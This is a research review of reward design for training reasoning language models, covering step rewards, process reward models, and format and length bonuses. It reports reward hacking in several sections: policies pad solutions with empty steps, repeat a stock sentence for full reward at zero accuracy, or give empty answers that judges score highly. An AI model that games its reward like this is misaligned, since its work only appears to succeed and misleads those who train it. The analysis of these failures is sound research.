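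In repeated measurements during the high-weight training, the cosine between the step reward's update and a separate estimate of the gradient of accuracy stayed between 0.969 and 1.000. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over the same training, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% and entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, whereas entropy stayed near 0.2 with a low weight. The high-weight policy also drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as the low-weight policy, measured by KL divergence, although their solutions were almost the same length.

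Singh and colleagues conclude that the policy probably over-optimized the reward, and that the reward did not start pointing the wrong way. That is plausible, but the cosine leaves out any part of the update that the trainer could also have achieved by giving whole rollouts different weights, and the harm may have come from that part. The learning rate was also close to the limit, and in the later, longer experiments the same rate damaged every method, including plain GRPO.

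Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of checking a reward's direction on a few batches. This common shortcut takes much less compute than a training run, but this reward would have passed the check throughout its collapse. A direction that raises accuracy for a small step can lower it for a large one, and rising entropy was a better sign of trouble here. The efficiency measure was also unreliable in one respect. It ranked the Monte-Carlo rewards correctly, but when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, it overestimated all five rewards they checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points, as much as most of these methods are meant to gain.

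The direction test also covered a reward resembling PRIME's, the log ratio between the policy and its reference. Before training, this reward had a cosine of −0.01, while the Monte-Carlo reward had an average cosine of 0.84. This is not evidence against PRIME itself, which trains a separate model for the numerator of the ratio.

### What longer reasoning might change

The VinePPO results and Singh and colleagues' results are compatible because they use different baselines. VinePPO was faster than PPO, which has a critic that takes a lot of compute, while Singh and colleagues compared step rewards with GRPO, which has no critic. Their VinePPO-style variant also uses five fixed cuts instead of one at every step, and it leaves out the original's fine-tuning on the task and its KL penalty. Neither paper timed the original VinePPO against GRPO.

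The more important difference is solution length, which was at most 768 tokens for Singh and colleagues but could reach 32,768 or more for R1-Zero. At the 380-token limit, 73% of the initial solutions were cut off before they finished, so part of what GRPO learned faster was to write shorter solutions. By the end, 22% of its solutions were still cut off, compared with 67% for the $k=4$ reward. With a 768-token limit, the deficit at equal tokens fell from about 14 points to 6.6. This could be because step credits help more in longer solutions, or just because fewer solutions were cut off.

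There is a good reason to expect more benefit from step credits as solutions get longer. Divide a rollout into $T$ segments and suppose the trainer knows the exact value $V_t$ after each one, with $V_0=p$ at the start and $V_T=r$ at the end. The changes in value are uncorrelated and add up to $r-p$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[(V_t-V_{t-1})^2\big]=p(1-p)$$

A correctness reward with a baseline of $p$ gives every segment a credit of $r-p$. The mean square of this credit is $p(1-p)$ per segment, or $Tp(1-p)$ over all $T$ segments. If the segments matter about equally to the gradient, exact step credits could therefore make updates up to $T$ times as efficient.

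But the number of sampled tokens grows at the same rate. With $k$ continuations at each of $T-1$ evenly spaced cuts, a rollout and its continuations take $1+k(T-1)/2$ times as many tokens as the rollout alone. For $k=4$ and many segments, this is about $2T$, so even exact values would make sampling only half as efficient per token as GRPO. With $k=1$, the multiple is only about $T/2$, but a value estimated from one continuation is always 0 or 1. The difference between two such estimates is about as noisy as the final reward, which removes the benefit. This rough calculation suggests that using continuations only to estimate values and then discarding them is unlikely to improve efficiency per token at any length.

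Sampling continuations could still be worthwhile when measured by training time. VinePPO's updates took less than twice as long as PPO's on the 7-billion-parameter model, despite all the extra text. Whether this holds for long reasoning depends on how much of the training time already goes to generation. If most of it does, as may happen with rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens, the percentage increase in training time would be much closer to that in tokens.

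Training on the continuations is one way to make up for the compute they use. In Singh and colleagues' efficiency test, this raised the $k=4$ reward's efficiency per token from 0.22 to 0.60 times GRPO's, though the training run that used a similar method was too slow to benefit. Choosing the cut positions more carefully might also help, because Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Most of the sampling at fixed positions therefore measures differences close to zero.

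Step credits may also make sense for a developer who has plenty of compute but few good problems. For that developer, the relevant comparison is after equal numbers of updates, where the Monte-Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Those leads come from the first 50 to 163 updates of training a small model. In a 43-run sweep that also compared methods at equal updates, but on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, no step reward exceeded plain GRPO's average gain.

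## Trained judges of reasoning steps and how policies exploit them

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. It can score every step in a rollout in one pass, without a reference answer and without sampling continuations during the policy's training. But a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### How a judge learns to score steps

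Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a typical recipe. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics question, and they kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. The model then wrote eight continuations from the end of every step. A step's label $y$ was 1 if any of the eight reached the right answer and 0 if none did. The judge learned to predict the label with its score $r$ by minimizing

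$$-\big[y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\big]$$

These labels use a lenient standard, since a step counts as good if any of eight continuations reaches the correct answer. If the model succeeds 30% of the time from a given step, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight will succeed. A high score therefore means only that the model still has some chance of reaching the correct answer.

Other judges are trained to predict whether each step is itself correct, usually on the 800,000 human labels that Lightman and colleagues published. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) built such a judge by replacing the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with one that outputs a score.

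*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of label "value" and "correctness". Neither kind teaches a judge to give an empty step a low score, because a sentence such as "Let us think carefully" contains no mistake and doesn't reduce the chance of success.

### Why adding up the scores invites padding

Gao and colleagues first tried the obvious reward, which is the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. With the weights in their main experiments, a rollout with $K$ steps earned

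$$R=5c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

before a KL penalty, where $c$ is the correctness reward and $r_k$ is the score of step $k$. Five steps at 0.9 add 4.5, and ten steps at 0.9 add 9. A correct solution with five such steps therefore earns 9.5, while a wrong one with eleven earns 9.9.

The policy learned to exploit this. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9, and then steps that contained a single word or an emoji. Even a step that scored 0.12 added to the total. The total reached 146, and a correct answer was worth about 3% of that.

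On MATH, the accuracy of this 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data with a shaping reward added to the correctness reward. Training on the correctness reward alone instead raised it to 30.6%. Keeping the correctness reward therefore does not prevent padding.

Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed the problem. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five, so a short trial would not have shown the collapse. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't remove the incentive either, because an empty step that scores above the average raises it.

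### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\mathrm{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With $\eta=0.8$, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.5 gets −0.3. No step can get a positive reward from the judge, so padding a solution with extra steps doesn't increase its total reward.

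*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

$$r_k^{\mathrm{delta}}=r_k-r_{k+1}$$

The last step earns only the correctness reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. When the trainer adds up the scores, all but the first step's cancel, so the total equals that score however long the solution is.

Suppose a solution has five steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the policy adds five empty steps that score 0.9 each. The table also includes the minimum, a rule that Cheng and colleagues proposed later:

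| Rule | Original five steps | With five empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Delta is not potential-based shaping, despite the resemblance, because the total reward still depends on the first step's score. It also leaves some incentive to write empty steps, though a smaller one. The rewards from any step onward add up to that step's score plus the correctness reward, so an empty step scored 0.98 gets more credit than a useful calculation scored 0.85, unless the calculation makes a right answer sufficiently more likely. Clipping the scores first removes this difference, because both steps then score zero.

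That may be why the two rules worked best together. These are accuracies on MATH with greedy decoding:

| Added to the correctness reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% |
| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

A difference of 0.9 points is no larger than the sampling error on 5,000 test problems. The combination also beat the correctness reward alone on nearly every measure for six models, all from 2024, which is better evidence that it helps. The repairs clearly stopped the damage, but the judge then improved results only slightly.

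### Taking the minimum

Developers also use step judges to pick the best of several finished solutions, and they often rank each solution by its lowest score. Cheng and colleagues brought the same rule into training. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then every step up to and including $w$ gets a credit of $r_w$, and the steps after it get none. To approximate this without changing the rest of the training code, they replaced each score with

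$$r_k^*=\frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_k,\qquad T=0.1$$

This formula puts most of the weight on the lowest score. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 become about 0.02, 0.48 and 0.02.

In one of their rollouts, the first three steps plan a solution and the next six carry it out with mistakes. Under the sum, the plan gets positive credit and the faulty solution gets negative credit, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. Under the minimum, every step becomes less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step falls the most.

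Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25, with or without some correctness rewards. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The minimum gave much better results:

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Judge only | Judge and some correctness |
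|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

In the last column, the judge scored every problem, and the correctness reward applied to a random tenth of them. Runs with the judge matched the accuracy of training on correctness alone in about 30% as many updates.

Nine-tenths of the gain from 48.3% to 53.3% comes from a single competition with 40 problems, on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. But the gains for the other two models are spread more evenly, at more than 3 points on those four benchmarks, so the advantage of combining the rewards is probably real.

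These figures all come from the best saved version of each model, but every run with the judge alone eventually went wrong. For the larger mathematics model, this happened at update 270, when the judge's reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. A developer would need some reference answers to notice this and stop training in time.

### Full reward for an empty answer

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to add steps but encourages leaving them out, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each real step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one low-scoring step, a risk that a response without any mathematics avoids.

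Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report a policy exploiting its judge in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a judge's scores as the reward. One judge, from the Qwen family, detects wrong steps, so they used the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 updates, the policy earned the full reward of 1.0 with 0% accuracy by writing the same sentence every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

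The other judge, Skywork, estimates the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with mistakes.

To measure how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions to the 2025 AIME reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the original policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's solutions, and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording, but it need not reflect better reasoning, and it produced almost no additional right answers. More generally, rewarding the wording of reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable record of how a model reached its answer.

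The accuracy figures are less informative than the responses, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. The model had little accuracy to lose, and a correctness reward might not have taught it much. The experiment left that reward out, so we cannot tell whether keeping it would have prevented the exploitation.

### A judge that learns without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared, on easier problems, a judge trained on human labels with one trained on the same solutions without labels. The second judge's training signal came from a 14-billion-parameter language model. This model received solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step, and its probabilities for those signs measured how plausible a proposed first mistake was. Processing about 13 solutions together made these estimates more reliable. The judge learned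 to propose first mistakes that scored as plausible.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule for up to 532 updates, with three runs per setting. These are the results with the judge as the only reward:

| Policy | Judge with human labels | Judge without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty responses from about update 30 | One-step responses from about update 100 |
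| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse before update 50 | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred updates | No collapse |

The judge trained on human labels gave an empty response a score of about 0.65. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same behavior, including responses of "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". They explain that such a judge processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect that nothing follows.

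The one-step responses made more sense but were no more useful. One problem was to find the sum of the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$. The policy wrote only that this gives two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and the judge scored the response 0.99.

The type of label seems to explain the difference. Gadetsky and colleagues trained another judge by the ordinary supervised method, but with labels produced by the judge that had learned without labels. The policy trained against this new judge put its entire solution into one long step instead of leaving the solution out.

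The judge without labels also produced good policies. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three mathematics benchmarks after training with this judge, compared with 43.2% after training on the correctness reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3% with the judge and 52.6% with the correctness reward. Because training used no reference answers, this is the strongest result in favor of a trained judge as the only reward. However, the same judge failed with Qwen2.5-7B, so its success depended on the policy.

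### Combining the judge with the checker

Cheng and colleagues conclude that correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems can largely prevent exploitation. But when Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same proportion with the judge trained on human labels, all three policies still collapsed, and in one run the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed earlier than it had without the correctness rewards. This is not very surprising, because an empty response still earned 0.65 on the other nine-tenths of the problems. Both groups' judges had learned from the same human labels, so whether a tenth is enough must depend on other details of the judge or the training.

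A checker can also reinforce bad behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that training collapsed at update 365 in a run with doubled judge scores. Four updates earlier, some long and highly repetitive responses had begun to reach right answers, and the checker gave them full reward. Treating such responses as wrong did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

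Another approach is to count step scores only when the final answer is correct, so that empty responses and padded wrong ones earn nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues' bonus for reasoning quality worked this way, but it scored the whole solution rather than each step. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) also makes the effect of step scores depend on whether the answer is correct. The scores still need a cap, or the policy can earn more by padding correct solutions. The larger drawback is that the step scores provide no training signal when every rollout fails.

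*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does the reverse and uses the judge only when every rollout in a group fails. All other groups get the usual GRPO update. Groups with no successes were common. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of those in a harder collection.

In a group with no successes, VeriGate adds up the judge's scores from each step to the end of the rollout. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracies on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

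| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores in failed groups, correctness elsewhere | 39.6% |
| VeriGate's step credits only | 34.0% |
| VeriGate's step credits in failed groups, correctness elsewhere | 41.6% |

Restricting the judge to failed groups prevented nearly all the harm, but the improvement over plain GRPO was small. Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains averaging about 20% across six benchmarks for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the larger model solved three of 30 problems instead of two.

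VeriGate may also bring back the incentive to pad solutions. If every step scores 0.9, the first step of a failed ten-step solution has a sum of 9, compared with 4.5 for a failed five-step solution. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the credits stay the same if all the sums in a group shift or scale together. That rules out some kinds of exploitation, but not making one rollout longer than the rest.

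A judge that had played no part in training also scored the policies. The policy trained only on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the judge used in training and 0.03 from the new one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it depended less on the quirks of one judge. But both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so a higher score from an independent judge did not mean more solved problems.

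A trainer can also use both signals on every problem. *PRPO* (2026) normalizes the step scores and shifts them to line up with the advantage from the final answer. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 64.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 61.2% with GRPO. According to the paper, when a judge is the only signal, low scores early in a solution can lead the policy to cut its responses short.

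### Step rewards without a trained judge

The largest reported advantage for step rewards comes from an experiment that did not use a trained judge. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, whose problems come with worked solutions. A program compared the calculations in each rollout with those in the worked solution. The process reward was the share of the rollout's steps that matched, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the worked solution. They mixed this with the correctness reward in different proportions:

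| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The 10-point gap between the process reward and the outcome reward is too large to come from the choice of 1,319 test questions. Chance in training could still explain part of it, because each figure comes from a single run. The mixture with a weight of 0.1 on steps did worse than either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but random variation between runs could also explain the result.

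The process reward suits GSM8K because the last calculation in a worked solution usually produces the answer, so matching the steps includes getting the answer right. The reward gave partial credit for a wrong solution while still favoring a correct one. This should help a very small model that often fails, for the same reason that the milestones helped in Clay and colleagues' experiment. Palandye and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the worked solutions, which a developer who has them could also do.

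The model's reasoning did not improve along with its answers. On 45 test questions, only 22% of the solutions from process-only training were logically valid, compared with 40% after outcome-only training and 60% with a weight of 0.9 on steps. The process-only solutions also differed most in length from the worked solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, despite the length penalty. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports more valid steps and more accurate lengths from process-only training. The percentages are rough with only 45 questions, but they don't support the idea that rewarding steps makes reasoning sound.

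### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped step judges

DeepSeek-AI used a step judge in *DeepSeekMath*, where it did somewhat better than scoring whole solutions. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed step judges among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek-AI wrote that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, that automatic labels were not good enough, and that human labeling does not scale. It also expected a trained judge to lead to reward hacking, and said that retraining the judge would take more compute and complicate training. It still thought step judges were useful for choosing among finished solutions.

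Later experiments support the concern about defining steps. The policy decides where its steps begin and end, so it can split its work into tiny steps, as in *Save the Good Prefix*, or put everything into one step, as Gadetsky and colleagues found. Long reasoning adds another difficulty. Models like R1 often correct their own mistakes, but under the minimum rule a corrected mistake still determines the credit for everything before it, so the policy may learn to avoid risky attempts.

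Evidence also supports the concern about reward hacking when a judge is the only reward, with the two mathematics models in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments as the main exceptions. The concern is less decisive when a checker scores every problem and the judge's contribution is limited, as with Clip and Delta. Those runs were stable, but the gains were small. Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey similarly finds that step judges are often better than whole-solution judges for selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

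Trained judges are more useful for proofs, because a proof in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a reference. DeepSeek-AI had left proofs out of R1's training data, but in November 2025 it trained a judge for them in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The judge reads a complete proof, describes any problems it finds and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. To discourage the judge from inventing problems, DeepSeek-AI trained another model to check whether they were real. Extra steps do not automatically earn more, because the judge scores the proof as a whole. As the policy improved, DeepSeek-AI retrained the judge on new proofs that were hard to assess. It accepted this extra work, which it had cited as a drawback of step judges in R1.

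## Bonuses added to the whole answer: format, length and partial credit

Many developers leave individual steps alone and add terms that score the finished response as a whole. Most of these terms take only a few lines of code, and each addresses a different problem:

| Term | What it scores | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the answer is in the prescribed box or tags | The checker cannot find the answer |
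| Language consistency | How much of the reasoning is in one language | The policy mixes languages and becomes hard to read |
| Length | The number of tokens | Rollouts hit the token limit or waste compute |
| Partial credit | How close the answer is to the right one | Every attempt fails and earns the same 0 |
| Overlap | Words in common with a reference solution | A near miss earns no more than nonsense |
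| Reward model | A trained model's opinion of the response | The checker rejects right answers in an unexpected form |

DeepSeek-AI used three kinds of whole-answer bonus: a format reward for R1-Zero, preference rewards for R1, and a reward for the share of R1's words that were in the target language. It added the language reward because R1-Zero had mixed languages, and this slightly lowered R1's accuracy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of Kimi k1.5 also saw unstable response lengths, and that length and repetition penalties are a common remedy. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a more recent model report, describes a length reward that backfired.

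Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is an alternative to a bonus for fixing format or language. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, found that Qwen3-4B-Base often mixed languages early in reinforcement learning. To prevent this, they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own responses, selected for being correct and entirely in English.

### A 0.05 bonus with the weight of a right answer

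Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard problem are wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.05 for putting its answer in a box. The mean reward is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about 2.65. The size of the bonus, $b$, makes no difference because it cancels:

$$\frac{b-b/8}{b\,\sqrt7/8}=\sqrt7\approx2.65$$

A lone right answer with a reward of 1 gets exactly the same advantage. If the trainer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the bonus keeps its intended size:

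| What one rollout in eight earned | Its advantage with division | Its advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for format | +2.65 | +0.044 |
| 1 for a right answer | +2.65 | +0.875 |

With division, the update reinforces every token in the boxed response at full strength, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

On hard problems, such groups can easily outnumber those that contain a right answer. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time and boxes its answer 20% of the time, independently. About 77% of groups would then contain only wrong answers that differ in format, and about 8% would contain a right answer. The bonus has little effect in a group with one unboxed right answer, one boxed wrong answer and six unboxed wrong ones, where the advantages are +2.64, −0.25 and −0.40 respectively.

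A simple format bonus usually does little lasting harm because the policy soon earns it every time. Once all eight rollouts contain a boxed answer, their format rewards are equal and cancel out. This may be why R1-Zero could learn well with a format reward as large as its correctness reward. Length rewards and reward-model scores are riskier because they differ between almost any two rollouts, so they keep producing updates.

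A drawback of dropping the division is that a rare success no longer gets extra weight. Vollmer instead divides by a scale calculated over the whole batch, which keeps a right answer worth 20 times as much as the format bonus, whatever else is in the group.

*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then rescales the total over the batch. The paper reports that this improved both format and correctness in a tool-calling task and prevented a collapse that occurred with GRPO in mathematics. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives two reasons for normalizing rewards separately. When a trainer normalizes only the sum, the reward with the largest scale dominates. Rewards that move in opposite directions can also nearly cancel, and dividing by the resulting tiny standard deviation magnifies noise.

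Separate normalization makes sense when the rewards are equally important, but it makes the problem with a small bonus worse. In the mixed group above, the right answer and the boxed wrong answer would both get $2.65-0.38=2.27$ before batch rescaling. A trainer who wants format to matter less has to weight the rewards after normalizing them. The knowledge-graph method does this for its own extra reward and raises the weight during training.

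### Rewarding the form of a physics solution

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a correctness reward with a denser one on physics problems, many of which include diagrams. The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained on 2,268 problems with 16 rollouts each. The dense reward started from the correctness reward and added:

- 0.10 for a boxed answer
- 0.15 for recognizable units
- 0.20 for a fraction that a program can parse
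- −0.25 for an answer that violates conservation of energy or momentum by more than 5%, on problems with the necessary annotation

Yang capped the total reward at 1. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.45, and a right answer always earned at least 0.85. The dense reward therefore never ranked a wrong answer above a right one, and its main effect was to rank wrong answers against each other.

Yang illustrates this with a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. Four of eight rollouts are right and earn 1 under either reward. The other four are wrong:

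| Answer | Form | Dense reward | Advantage, dense | Advantage, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | Units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| 42.0 | A fraction but no units | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| 19.8 | Units but no fraction | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| None | No box | 0.00 | −1.59 | −1.00 |

(Yang reports slightly different advantages, which do not follow from these rewards.) The answer of 19.8 barely misses the checker's 1% tolerance, yet its penalty is twice that of the better-formatted 42.0, because the dense reward gave partial credit for looking like a physics solution and ignored how close the answer was.

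During training, the dense reward "flipped" 14.3% of rollout pairs within groups, and 87% of the flipped pairs were in what Yang calls the all-wrong subgroup. That term must refer to the wrong answers within mixed groups, because the training procedure removed problems on which every rollout failed. A correctness reward scores all wrong answers alike, so most of the flips broke ties rather than reversed rankings.

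After 60 updates, the correctness reward was ahead on three of four open-ended benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | Dense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | +6.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | −0.7 |

On multiple-choice questions, the dense reward led by at most 0.6 points.

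Each reward had only one run in this comparison. When Yang repeated the correctness-only training with two more random seeds, the PhysReason score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a gap of 8.9 points on that benchmark could be partly luck. The standard deviations were only 1.5 points on OlympiadBench-Physics and 1.7 on PhysOlym-A, so the gaps there are better evidence. Yang did not test the bonuses one at a time, so it is unclear whether one of them caused most of the harm.

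Removing problems the model always failed also removed the case in which a format bonus has the most influence. If those problems had been included, the dense reward might have done worse, because in some groups the model would have had only format to learn from.

### Keeping a reward model within bounds

Tao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about ranking wrong answers. Their method, HERO, is based on the observation that checkers miss right answers. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats, one rule-based checker accepted 68% of the right answers and another only 39%. A reward model trained on mathematics accepted 92% of the right answers at a lenient threshold, but it also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

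HERO lets the checker sort each group into right and wrong, and uses the reward model only to rank the answers within each set. If $s$ is an answer's reward-model score, and the minimum and maximum are over the answers in the same set, the reward is

$$\hat r=c-\alpha+2\alpha\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

where $c$ is 1 for answers the checker accepts and 0 for the rest. With $\alpha=0.05$, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one, however much it likes it.

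Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time and tested it on problems whose answers were easy or hard to check:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
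| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO did best in every comparison, and it also had the highest averages with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. Its gain was smallest in training on hard-to-check problems, where Tao and colleagues might have hoped it would help most. They chose those problems because a generated solution had failed the checker, so some may have been difficult to solve rather than hard to check.

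The bounds appear to be essential. When Tao and colleagues simply added the two rewards with various weights, the best result on the easy-to-check tests was 58.7%, about the same as with the checker alone. When they trained with the reward model alone on the hard-to-check problems, its average score rose above 40 by update 150, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. A reward model ten times as large made little difference to HERO.

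Most of the benefit came from ranking the wrong answers. On the easy-to-check tests, this alone raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4%, compared with 60.3% for ranking only the right answers. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4%. Yang's bonuses also ranked wrong answers, but by their form. HERO's ranking came from a model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and some of the supposedly wrong answers it ranked highest were probably right ones that the checker had missed. The two results are compatible because breaking ties among wrong answers helps if the ranking is related to correctness.

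Despite HERO's small range, the reward model's scores can still have a large effect when every answer in a group is wrong. HERO always stretches the scores to fill the range, even if they are nearly identical. If the trainer then divides by the group's standard deviation, the ranking of these wrong answers gets as much weight as correctness does in groups with both right and wrong answers.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight between 0.4 and 3.0, depending on how much the reward model's scores vary. The division would cancel this weight too, because multiplying a whole group's rewards by the same number has no effect after normalization. Tao and colleagues report that the weights raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%. Either their trainer did not divide, or the gain was due to chance, which is quite possible with 250 problems.

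### Credit for being close

Partial credit works best when answers closer to the correct one reflect better solutions. For document reconstruction, the fraction of paragraphs in the right place is a natural measure of closeness. In mathematics, numerical closeness is less informative, because an answer of 118 instead of 117 may come from a nearly perfect solution or from a lucky guess.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaPO*, compare the whole solution with a reference to distinguish a good attempt that fails at the last step from one that makes no sense. Their reward is ROUGE-L, a measure from text summarization research. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ (recall) is the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers and $P$ (precision) is the fraction of the response it covers.

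A 100-word solution that copies the reference except for one wrong number scores 0.99, while a correct solution by another method may score much lower. Long reasoning also scores badly. A 2,000-word response that contains all 100 words of the reference in order has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.05, so it scores about 0.10. Yuan and colleagues report that combining this reward with a new way of calculating advantages gives better results than GRPO, but the overlap term still seems a poor fit for models that explore and correct themselves at length.

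In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) show that results can vary widely with the choice of bonus. They had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions for GSM8K, ten at a time, and told it after each round how well the earlier ones had worked. They tested each function in a separate run, adding it to the same base reward and training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 500 updates.

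The base reward included partial credit. An exact answer earned 3 points, one within 10% earned 0.9, one within 20% earned 0.5, and other wrong answers lost 1.5. Format affected the total more than correctness did. A wrong answer with all the right tags earned 3.5 points in total, while a response without tags earned −6.5. Correcting the tagged answer added 4.5 points.

Ahmadi and colleagues ranked the functions by F1, which here combines how often a readable answer was right with how rarely the policy failed to give one. The base reward alone reached 0.609. Three additions ruined training:

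| Added reward function | F1 |
|---|---|
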